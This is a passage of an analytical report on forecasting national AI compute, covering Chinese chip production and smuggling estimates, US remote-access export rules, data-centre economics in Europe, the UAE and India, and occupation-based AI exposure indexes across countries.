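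The current figure is 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre. The comparison indicates how far China is from having a single site of that size that uses its own chips, but it doesn't measure national totals, because China may spread its compute over more sites. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment but not chips, so Epoch AI infers the number of chips partly from company statements. For the next large building, it assumes that Huawei fills about 76% of the reported capacity.

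### How uncertain inputs become a smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analyst gives each unknown a range of plausible values, draws a value for each at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median and interval are calculated from those totals.

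One version of the calculation starts from publicly alleged diversions, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. If the discounted figure is 130,000, which roughly fits Epoch AI's results, the true total is 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, 520,000 at 25%, and about 160,000 at 80%. The detection rate has more influence on the answer than any other input, but nobody has measured it. Epoch AI bases its median of 25% partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

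Two of the alleged cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000 H100e, and Epoch AI says the true number for one of them may be zero.

Epoch AI's other version starts from sellers inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles per year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for sales that bypass them. The product of these two wide ranges has a long upper tail because a few draws combine many sellers with large volumes. This version gives a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the version based on diversions.

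Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, which produces a narrower range than either alone. The narrower range is justified to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent, but both rely partly on the same journalism and probably include some of the same chips. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than the published interval.

ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was 452,000 H100e through 2025. It differs from Epoch AI's by 23% in the number of chips but by 47% in compute, mainly because Epoch AI believes more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. The agreement between the estimates is only limited evidence that they are accurate, since both build on a method from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

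Trade records provide a separate test. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade is worth roughly 150,000 H100e at most, well below Epoch AI's median, as expected for a single route. This gap makes an estimate near zero hard to defend, but it can't show whether the total is closer to 500,000 or 1.5 million H100e.

The share of China's compute that comes from smuggling is equally uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production through 2025, so smuggled chips would make up between 19% and 57% of the total across the range of smuggling estimates. The trend is also hard to extend to 2030 because smuggling responds to export rules. The median estimate of smuggled compute rose from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 restriction made legal chips scarcer. A forecast that combines high smuggling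 with high legal imports may therefore count the same demand twice.

### Rented compute and the rules of November 2026

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent American chips in another country without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. (The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is why the term appears in recent titles.)

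The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than frontier training requires. A data centre may also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. BIS will decide case by case and exempts systems that only recommend products or posts.

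The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The effects began before the February deadline. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and the Chinese developer Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to press reports cited by Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

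Reuters also reported on 26 November that Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. This is weak evidence that the rule has slowed Chinese AI, because the rule had been in force for only a week and Reuters' source attributed the delay partly to American companies' success in blocking distillation. The source said the new restrictions could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not comment. Days earlier, it had released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims performs like models three to four times as large.

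Moonshot is a better test because it trains on rented compute and favours foreign suppliers. A source told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all foreign compute. That is a worst case, since BIS may grant licences and Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due in January 2027, but the source expects it around mid-2027. A delay would be consistent with a loss of compute but would not prove that this was the cause, because safeguards against distillation have also slowed Moonshot.

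The two restrictions may affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mostly hinders the refinement of existing models, so it has an effect sooner. Losing rented compute hinders the long initial training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, whereas Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei. If he is right, a national total will not show large differences between companies.

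### Adding the sources together

The table below adds up China's sources of compute for 2028 under two sets of assumptions, which are illustrations, not forecasts. The restrictive case includes only domestic production. The permissive case assumes sales of a million H200s, as much smuggling as in 2025, and foreign rentals equal to a fifth of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated for China in April 2026.

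| Source | Restrictive case, million H100e | Permissive case, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chips made abroad | 0 | 0 |
| Legal imports | 0 | 1.0 |
| Smuggling | 0 | 0.5 |
| Foreign rentals | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The domestic production estimate here is Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei, scaled up to cover other Chinese designers on the assumption that they get as much compute from each gigabyte of memory as Huawei does. Over longer periods, a purchased chip stays in the national stock for years, but rented compute is lost when the contract ends, so a forecaster should count only the rented compute available in the forecast year.

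In this example, licensing policy more than doubles China's gain, which could decide whether a company like Moonshot can train its next model. But the gain rises only from 1.5% to 3.6% of Nvidia's expected output of nearly 100 million H100e. Licences are important for forecasting Chinese companies' release dates, though the growth of Chinese memory production matters more for the ratio between the two countries' compute in 2030.

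These totals do not measure usable compute. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* described data centres sitting idle in China even though the country was short of AI chips. Companies and local governments without the necessary expertise had bought chips and scattered them across poor sites, where developers could not easily use them.

### The case for faster catch-up

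Some analysts expect China to close the gap sooner. In *Escape Velocity*, the American analyst firm Futurum predicts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI logic chips in 2027–2028 and for the latest class of HBM in 2028. Epoch AI's forecast for memory quality is similar, since it reads Huawei's plans as implying nearly that class of HBM by the end of 2028. The two disagree more about logic chips. Futurum cites Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue, which by Futurum's count rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the $7.5 billion that the Financial Times reported for all of 2025, unless sales were heavily concentrated at the end of the year. Revenue can also rise because chips are scarce and expensive, so it is a poor measure of compute.

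In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao makes a stronger argument that China may not need to match Nvidia chip for chip if Huawei can connect far more chips into one machine. Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive at the level of whole systems, but notes that communication between distant chips can slow such large systems, and that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge this. Larger systems also make better use of China's existing chips, but they don't increase the number of chips it has.

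Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. By Epoch AI's ratings, 50,000 recent Ascend chips would equal roughly 25,000 to 40,000 H100e. If Meituan's claim holds up, Chinese hardware can already support large training runs, and DeepSeek's failure in 2025 is a poor guide to 2027. Triolo calls 2027 critical for whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

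State money may help build the missing factories. A Chinese national fund worth about $138 billion now invests in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*, which also puts American private investment in AI at about 12 times China's. Only part of the fund is for chips, and Epoch AI's forecast already assumes a very rapid expansion of memory production. More money would change the forecast most if it improved yields or produced advanced lithography machines sooner.

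China may also have an advantage in electricity, which matters because its chips use a lot of it. Epoch AI's projection for the next large building at Horinger implies about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 2.1 at the buildings now running. Plentiful power would let China tolerate that, but it wouldn't make up for a shortage of chips from SMIC and CXMT. A contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, sees a very serious chance that China will overtake the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters advanced lithography while American developers run short of power. Epoch AI also expects China to produce its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030.

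## Scenarios for countries outside the United States and China

Most other countries will import nearly all of their AI chips, so forecasting their compute largely means forecasting where companies will build data centres. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the world's total compute and estimates Europe's share. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, estimates what a single data centre would be worth in each of ten countries. Both groups are also advocates. Juijn and colleagues want Europe to build far more compute, and the Carnegie researchers want the United States and other democracies to host most of the world's.

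### What Europe must build to keep its share

Juijn and colleagues describe their scenario, in which Europe slides into irrelevance, as "disciplined imagination, not a prediction". Its compute figures come from a more conventional forecast, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 and 373 GW in 2031. Annual growth slows from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Yearly growth factors of 2.2, 1.9, 1.65, 1.45 and 1.25 would fit these figures, since together they turn 30 GW into about 375 GW.

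The forecast includes a check on whether chipmakers could produce enough chips for the world to reach 373 GW of AI compute, which would require about 343 GW of new capacity. About 700 EUV machines by 2031 could produce enough chips for 780–870 GW from 2026 onwards if they made only AI chips. The new capacity would therefore take 39–44% of their output.

Europe now has about 5% of the total, or 1.5 GW. The table shows what different shares would require, with costs calculated at two prices per gigawatt. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs almost $40 billion, but their figures for a cluster of 100,000 chips ($3–5 billion and 130–180 megawatts) imply about $26 billion. Both prices rest largely on one consultancy's estimates, and the table's costs are a rough calculation that neither group of researchers made.

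| Europe in 2031 | Capacity | New capacity since the start of 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds nothing more | 1.5 GW (0.4% of the world) | 0 | 0 |
| Holds 5% | 19 GW | 17 GW | $450–690 billion |
| Completes known projects | 21 GW (5.6%) | 19.5 GW | $510–780 billion |
| Reaches 15% | 56 GW | 54.5 GW | $1.4–2.2 trillion |

Europe therefore has to build more than eleven times its present capacity just to keep its share. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, which would pay for roughly 6–9 GW if all of it went into data centres. Private companies would have to pay for most of the rest. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They also assume that owners replace chips every four years, so having 56 GW in 2031 would cost more than the table shows.

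Time may be a tighter limit than money. In the Europe 2031 forecast, most of the additional capacity opens in 2030 and 2031, even if Europe had decided in 2026 to pursue it. Europe would have to add about 35 GW in those two years, on top of the known projects. Carnegie estimates that a typical 100-megawatt (MW) project in Germany takes 42 months from approval to first operation and another year to reach full capacity. A project approved in January 2027 would therefore reach full capacity in mid-2031, not counting the time needed to find the site or obtain the first permits.

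Running 55 GW continuously would also use about 480 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024, according to Frederike's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*.

### How firm is the 5% forecast?

The European figure comes from a list of existing and announced projects, while the world figure comes from assumptions about growth and chip production. Mixing these methods can distort Europe's share. On the growth path above, the world would have 66 GW at the end of 2026. The Europe 2031 forecast puts Europe at about 2 GW by then, only 3% of the world total. In that forecast, Europe's share then rises to 8% in 2028, or between 10 and 17 GW, before falling to just over 5%.

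The rise requires Europe to increase its capacity at least fivefold in about two years. The later fall may be partly an artefact, because companies have probably not yet announced many of the sites they will open in 2031. Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that their list may miss unpublished plans and include sites that companies never build. They expect these errors to partly offset each other.

AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) counts 101 projects in the same data and finds that the ten largest account for more than half of planned capacity. It also notes that one Dutch project may be counted twice. AI World gives France about 2.4 GW and 35.3% of Europe's total, which implies only 6.8 GW for the whole continent. The forecast gives France 37% of almost 21 GW, or about 7.7 GW. The 2.4 GW figure is probably wrong, because AI World also reports a 15-fold increase for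 Europe, which fits a total of 21 GW much better.

Europe's share depends just as much on the world total. If the world reached 200 GW in 2031 rather than 373 GW, the same European projects would make up more than 10% of the total, and a 15% share would require 30 GW. A chip shortage could keep the total that low, but it could also delay the European projects.

If Europe reached a 15% share, most of that compute would be moved from elsewhere rather than added to the total, because chipmakers are already producing near their limit. In the forecast, about nine percentage points come from the American share, which would otherwise be a little under 70%. This depends on American companies choosing European sites over American ones, a choice the Carnegie model is meant to explain.

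### What one data centre is worth in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a new 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips. They calculate its value over twelve years of operation plus what the business would be worth afterwards. In simplified form,

V = Σ CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + 8E / (1 + r)¹²

where CFₜ is the cash left in year t after costs and taxes, E is average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and r is the discount rate, which makes later money worth less. The researchers set r at about 6% after inflation, the estimated cost of capital for large technology companies.

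The model includes the price of power and the time needed to get it. In one version, the owner waits for a grid connection. In the other, the owner runs gas turbines or engines on site until the connection is ready. The published results average the two. For permits, the model counts only delays after approval, because the researchers found earlier planning too hard to compare across countries. It leaves out chip allocation and assumes that every country can buy the servers it wants at about the same price. The model therefore cannot show how export licences would affect the United Arab Emirates, and it does not forecast how much compute any country or bloc will have.

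A site in the UAE is worth the most, 3.5% more than one in the United States, which ranks second. Finland and Canada are next, India is fifth and Germany is last. The estimated time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 40 in South Korea. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, and finishing a year sooner would lift India to second.

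An American site is worth about $10 billion in the model. These changes reduce its value as follows:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

In the model, delay costs more than anything else a government controls, and this result follows almost directly from the discount rate. Moving every payment back one year at a 6% discount rate lowers the value by 5.7%, close to the model's 5.5%. At 10%, which may be more realistic for a company that borrows at high rates, the same delay would cost about 9%. The calculation leaves out any advantage an AI developer gains by training a model sooner, so delay could cost a developer even more.

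The ranking of countries is less secure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners earn the same revenue everywhere, although in their model a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value. When they compared cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips, prices in most countries were within a 10% band, but South Korea's were 23% higher. At that ratio, a lasting 10% difference in revenue would change a site's value by about 17%, far more than the UAE's lead over the United States. They argue that costs and delays drive most of the differences between countries, but this holds only if prices converge.

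The timelines also rely heavily on judgement. The US estimates start from the averages for projects tracked by Epoch AI, which were 13 months with on-site power and 25 with a grid connection. These were raised to 18 and 30 because grid queues are growing and the sample probably favours fast projects. Far fewer comparable sites were available for other countries, and the UAE estimate depends largely on one unfinished campus. The UAE's two-month lead is worth only about 1% at a 6% discount rate, so most of its advantage must come from other inputs, such as tax, or from the model counting time in whole years.

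GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs for a 100 MW site in the UAE and the United States, with cheaper energy in the United States. It did not include the time needed to connect to the grid. Together, the two studies suggest that the UAE attracts companies through speed, money or political support rather than low running costs.

### Plans and construction in the UAE and India

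Very large announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 GW. In the Europe 2031 forecast, all countries outside the United States, China and Europe together have about 11% of world compute by the end of the decade. That share of the 2031 total would be 41 GW, so these projects would supply less than three fifths of it even if companies completed them all.

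The UAE accounts for 5 GW of the announcements. Construction of its Stargate campus, a project with OpenAI, began in mid-2025. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Epoch AI's median date for completing the first 1.4 GW is January 2028, and its optimistic date is the third quarter of 2027. Even if the median date holds, the country would have just over a quarter of the planned campus at the start of 2028. That would still be a large increase, because the country had no data centre of 100 MW or more at the time of GovAI's cost study.

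War could delay data centre construction in the UAE. Iran struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026 and has threatened the Stargate campus. In Carnegie's short-war case, construction takes six months longer, building costs excluding computers rise by 10%, and yearly war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment. A UAE site is then worth 1.7% less than an American one. A prolonged war, with a one-year delay and twice the added costs, makes it 7.8% less valuable and ranks the UAE sixth.

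India also has about 5 GW of very large projects on the Europe 2031 list: 3 GW from Reliance, 1 GW from Adani and Google, and 1 GW from Digital Connexion. Completed sites are much smaller. Colt, a data-centre company, took six years to go from buying land in Mumbai to operating a 100 MW site, which is 2% of the announced total. Carnegie's appendix gives roughly three and a half years for Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai because it counts from the announcement or the start of construction. One of the two was finished in 2024.

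From these and several smaller projects, the Carnegie researchers estimate that a site on India's grid takes 39 months to start operating. A site approved in February 2026, when Reliance presented its investment plan, would open around May 2029. Most of India's planned gigawatts are therefore unlikely to affect a forecast for 2028. India's new tax holiday for foreign companies could save an eligible 100 MW site more than $500 million and might make India more attractive than the United States, but it won't speed up the construction of power lines. A line between Indian states typically takes 30 to 36 months to build, and land disputes can add years.

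These sites show how fast each country builds, but not how much AI compute it has in operation nationally. A forecaster who uses the announced 5 GW for either country will overstate its compute for the next few years.

### When a country depends on foreign models

Most countries will not train a frontier model even if they build some data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If this growth continues, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Research staff account for a quarter to half of development cost, and a government cannot easily hire people as experienced as those at the leading companies.

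The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls quickly. A 2024 study found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions in 2026.

These rates give a rough estimate of how far behind a given budget leaves a country:

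lag in years = ln(F / B) / (ln g + ln a)

Suppose a country's budget is a tenth of the cost of a frontier training run, that cost grows 2.8-fold a year, and the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls 2.8-fold a year. The best model the country can afford is then about 13 months behind the frontier. If the budget doesn't grow, the lag increases to about 19 months after a year. Distillation or cheaper hardware would shorten the lag, and a lack of skilled staff would lengthen it.

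Countries that buy access to foreign models avoid the lag only as long as the supplier's government allows it. The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic its licence requirement on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used of the two models on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. A 26 June exemption for the other model covered only certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees. Customers of different cloud companies lost the models at the same time because the requirement applied to the developer. Having a data centre in France or India would not have helped a customer run them.

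The nineteen-day restriction shows that a dependent country's access can drop abruptly, which a forecast based on a steady lag will miss. The country's usable capability would then fall to that of the best model it can still run. Nineteen days is too short to show what a long restriction would do to a country's economy.

A country that loses access to foreign AI services would lose less capability if it had stored a copy of an open-weight model and had enough chips to run it. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 chips for that model. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, so a government that relies on a foreign website or cloud company for its backup model could lose that too.

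Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services would cost a country tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. They recommend this approach, along with negotiated guarantees of access, for countries that start with little. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and they give the costs only as orders of magnitude.

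### Is domestic compute worth the cost?

A country can rent compute abroad, as the World Bank's trade figures show, so its companies may still be able to use AI despite a shortage at home. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, sees the Gulf as a place where American firms could sell computing to countries that cannot build enough themselves. The buyer avoids the construction cost and the risk that its chips will soon be out of date.

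Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that hosting compute, unlike renting it, lets a government tax and inspect data centres and require them to keep certain data in the country. They also compare compute to oil and suggest that a country with even a single-digit percentage of world supply might gain influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Juijn and colleagues likewise want Europe to host enough compute that other governments would hesitate to restrict Europe's access to AI.

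Frederike doubts that hosting would make Europe much more independent. American cloud companies would own much of the new European capacity and use it to run American models, and they would expect tax breaks, cheap power or looser rules in return. If models become interchangeable, Europe could later have bought the same access for much less. The countries that Juijn and colleagues want as Europe's negotiating partners would also compete with it for the same chips. The Center for a New American Security's index of national AI programmes, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, supports part of this criticism. About 70% of the projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

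In June 2026 Europe lost access even though it hosted about 5% of the world's AI compute. This is evidence against the claim that a small share gives a country influence, but it did not really test the claim, because no European government had threatened to shut down American data centres. Europe's experience with satellite navigation supports the claim. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis, and few European governments would now want to give Galileo up.

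The case for a modest domestic reserve is stronger than the case for a 15% share. A reserve costs little, keeps essential services running if a supplier withdraws, and is useful whether or not the frontier keeps advancing quickly. A much larger build-out can make sense where private companies pay for it and the grid can support it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want more countries to host data centres, but they advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections rather than subsidise such a profitable industry.

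## National exposure indexes: which economies AI could change most

AI could greatly change the economy of a country with few chips, because its workers can use models that run abroad. National exposure indexes use the jobs people do now to estimate how large that change could be. Exposure through the supply of chips is calculated separately, from trade data. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculate a jobs-based index for 141 countries. Like other exposure measures, the index is not a forecast of adoption, wages or job losses.

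### The formula and its ingredients

The index is an average:

nᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼeⱼ / Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here eⱼ is occupation j's exposure score, which is the same in every country, and cᵢⱼ is the number of people in country i who work in that occupation. Each occupation is therefore weighted by its share of the country's employment. The table applies the formula to two invented countries.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Share of jobs, Country A | Share of jobs, Country B |
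|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 0.60 | 40% | 5% |
| Shop workers | 0.30 | 40% | 20% |
| Farmers | 0.10 | 20% | 75% |
| National exposure | | 0.38 | 0.165 |

For Country B the sum is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.165. Farmers account for almost half of it, despite their low score, because there are so many of them.

The real occupational scores come from researchers at the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO). The international list of occupations doesn't break jobs down into detailed tasks, so they used Poland's, which lists 29,753 tasks. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model on the results to score the rest. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. Because the scores are based on workers' and experts' opinions about automation, Luxembourg's 0.37 doesn't mean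 that AI could save 37% of working hours there.

Murugan and colleagues then average the occupations into 40 broad groups, because national employment statistics are no more detailed than that. Every occupation in a group has the same weight, however many people do it. One group contains both lawyers and musicians, so a country where most workers in that group are lawyers would get the same score for it as a country where most are musicians.

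As a check, Murugan and colleagues replaced the ILO scores with two sets of American ones. The ranking of countries hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 in both cases, so the choice among published scores matters little. The check doesn't test whether one score per occupation suits every country, because all three sets use a single score for each occupation.

The ranking also depends on the kind of AI the raters had in mind. Earlier measures of computerisation pointed to lower-paid workers in routine jobs, while recent ones point to analytical, administrative and managerial work, according to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026). If robots became much better at physical work, countries with many farmers and builders would move up the ranking.

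### Which countries and workers score highest

Luxembourg has the highest score, 0.37, and Burundi the lowest, 0.14. Singapore scores almost as high as Luxembourg, the United States scores 0.32 and India 0.22. Luxembourg ranks first mainly because of finance, with professionals and associate professionals in business and administration accounting for 38.7% of its total exposure. In Burundi, only 3.1% of workers have white-collar jobs, and subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for nearly 70% of exposure. Burundi's 0.14 is therefore close to the floor of the scale and does not mean that AI could do a seventh of the country's work.

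The white-collar share of employment (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. That share is 61% in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. National income per head explains 77% of the variation, and a score that Murugan and colleagues built from the mental and physical demands of each occupation explains 97%. The index is therefore very nearly a measure of how many people work with documents and computers rather than with their hands.

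Women are more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, and the median difference is 13.7% of national exposure. Women more often work in offices and shops, and these jobs together explain 88% of the variation in the gender gap. In the Philippines, women score 0.30 and men 0.22. India is an exception, at 0.20 for women and 0.22 for men, because more of its working women are in farming and household businesses.

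None of these numbers measures whether a worker gains or loses. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre where generative AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%, with larger gains for less experienced staff. In India or the Philippines, where call centres employ many people, the same improvement could bring in more foreign business or reduce the number of workers needed. In a release carried by eTrade for all, the ILO presents its scores as potential exposure, not actual job losses.

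Averaging tasks also hides bottlenecks. Suppose AI can do half the tasks in each of two occupations, so the index gives both the same score. If the remaining tasks in one occupation have to happen in sequence and take most of the time, its output may barely rise, while the other could double its output with the same staff.

### Does exposure predict more than national income?

Murugan and colleagues tested the index against Anthropic's data on Claude use per person, OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use, and Microsoft's adoption series. An increase of 0.10 in exposure is associated with about 12 times as much Claude use per person. It is also associated with higher adoption on Microsoft's measure, by about 20 percentage points in the paper's regression table and 19 in its introduction.

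But rich countries have both more office work and more AI use, so the index could be just a proxy for income. The study uses regressions to address this, and the table shows the percentage of the variation between countries that each set of predictors explains.

| Predictors | Claude use | ChatGPT rank | Microsoft adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 77 | 81 | 61 |
| Income per head | 84 | 87 | 60 |
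| White-collar share | 79 | 83 | 65 |
| Income and exposure | 85 | 89 | 64 |
| Income and white-collar share | 86 | 91 | 67 |
| All three | 86 | 91 | 67 |

Exposure improves predictions only slightly once income is known. Adding it to income raises the explained variation by about two percentage points for Claude and ChatGPT and four for Microsoft's series. Without accounting for income, 0.10 more exposure goes with 12 times the Claude use and about 20 more points of adoption. Among countries with the same income, it goes with 2.3 times the Claude use and about 12 more points of adoption.

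The white-collar share is a slightly better predictor than exposure, and exposure adds nothing measurable once the regression includes both that share and income. The estimate for Microsoft's series is then about −1 percentage point per 0.10 of exposure, with a standard error of 5 points. This is too imprecise to rule out an independent effect of exposure, because the three predictors are so closely correlated that data from about a hundred countries aren't enough to separate their effects.

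Comparing workers within the same country avoids confounding by national income. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a survey of 35 European countries and finds that in every one, workers in more exposed occupations are more likely to use generative AI at work. The relationship is statistically significant in all but Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo, where low overall adoption makes the estimates imprecise. On one widely used set of American exposure scores, the share of workers using AI is about 6 percentage points higher in occupations that score 0.10 higher, after adjusting for age, sex and country. The difference falls to 2.6 points after also adjusting for education, computer use and type of workplace.

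Occupational exposure scores contain information about who uses AI, although much of it overlaps with data on education and computer use. They add little to a national forecast if figures for income and white-collar work are available. They are more useful for identifying which groups of workers within a country AI could affect.

Exposure is also a rough guide to adoption in any single country. Singapore's exposure is 0.045 higher than that of the United States. On the line that Murugan and colleagues fitted to Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026, that difference corresponds to adoption about 9 points higher. The actual gap in Microsoft's figures for the next quarter was 31 points.

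### When the same job differs between countries

The index gives an accountant in a paper-based office the same score as one who works on a computer all day, even though AI can take over fewer of the first accountant's tasks. Most exposure studies have this problem in some form, because they take their tasks from O\*NET, an American database of occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that applying such data abroad is difficult because occupational structures differ, especially between rich and poor countries. Using tasks from Poland, as the ILO does, doesn't remove this difficulty.

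Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, measured the differences with surveys that ask workers what they do. They started from existing scores for how closely AI relates to workplace abilities such as memorisation and written expression. They then used American survey answers to work out which tasks go with each of 35 abilities. The 18 survey questions cover things like how often people use email, write computer code or do long spells of physical work. The researchers applied the same relationships to answers from 53 countries to give each country its own scores for occupations. For 55 more countries without suitable surveys, they predicted the scores from income, education, internet use and similar data.

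When the same scores were used for every country, average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average (a standard deviation is the typical spread among American workers). With country-specific scores, the gap widened to 0.8. Differences in tasks within occupations explained 78% of the variation between countries and the mix of occupations explained 31%, with the overlap between the two accounting for the remaining −9%. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries.

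This is strong evidence against using fixed scores for office jobs in poor countries. But the 78% doesn't apply directly to Murugan and colleagues' index, where the difference between Burundi and Luxembourg comes from farming. Lewandowski and colleagues left skilled farm workers out of every country's figures because the surveys in 12 poorer countries covered only urban areas.

Suppose that clerks in the invented Country B work mostly on paper and should score 0.40 instead of 0.60. With farmers included, the gap between the two countries grows only from 0.215 to 0.225, and the difference in tasks accounts for 4% of the new gap. Without farmers, the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.13, and the difference in tasks accounts for 31%. If Murugan and colleagues adopted country-specific scores, rich countries would probably still rank above poor ones, but the order of countries with a similar mix of jobs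 is much less certain to hold.

Murugan and colleagues defend the single score by suggesting that differences between occupations within each broad group may matter more than differences in the same occupation between countries. They may be right, but that would add a second source of error without reducing the error from ignoring differences between countries. In a 2026 ILO working paper, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler also allow an occupation's score to vary by country. Murugan and colleagues note that this takes a more complex procedure and that, when they wrote, the ILO group had not published results for individual countries. The two indexes therefore could not yet be compared country by country.

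The 141 countries exclude China, Canada and Saudi Arabia, which lack sufficiently detailed employment figures. Lewandowski and colleagues have survey data for China and Canada. They calculate that the difference in computer use at work between the United States (75% of workers) and China (58%) corresponds to 0.10 standard deviations of exposure, or 15% of the exposure gap between the two countries. This implies a total gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation, which would put China closer to the least developed countries than to the United States. The Chinese data come from urban surveys in 2016 and 2023, so they may miss recent changes.

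Exposure also changes as work changes. Lewandowski and colleagues found that it rose between the early 2010s and the early 2020s in 12 of 13 high-income countries, mainly because people in the same occupations used computers more. Forecasting exposure in 2031 would therefore also require forecasting computer use.

### Exposure through workers abroad

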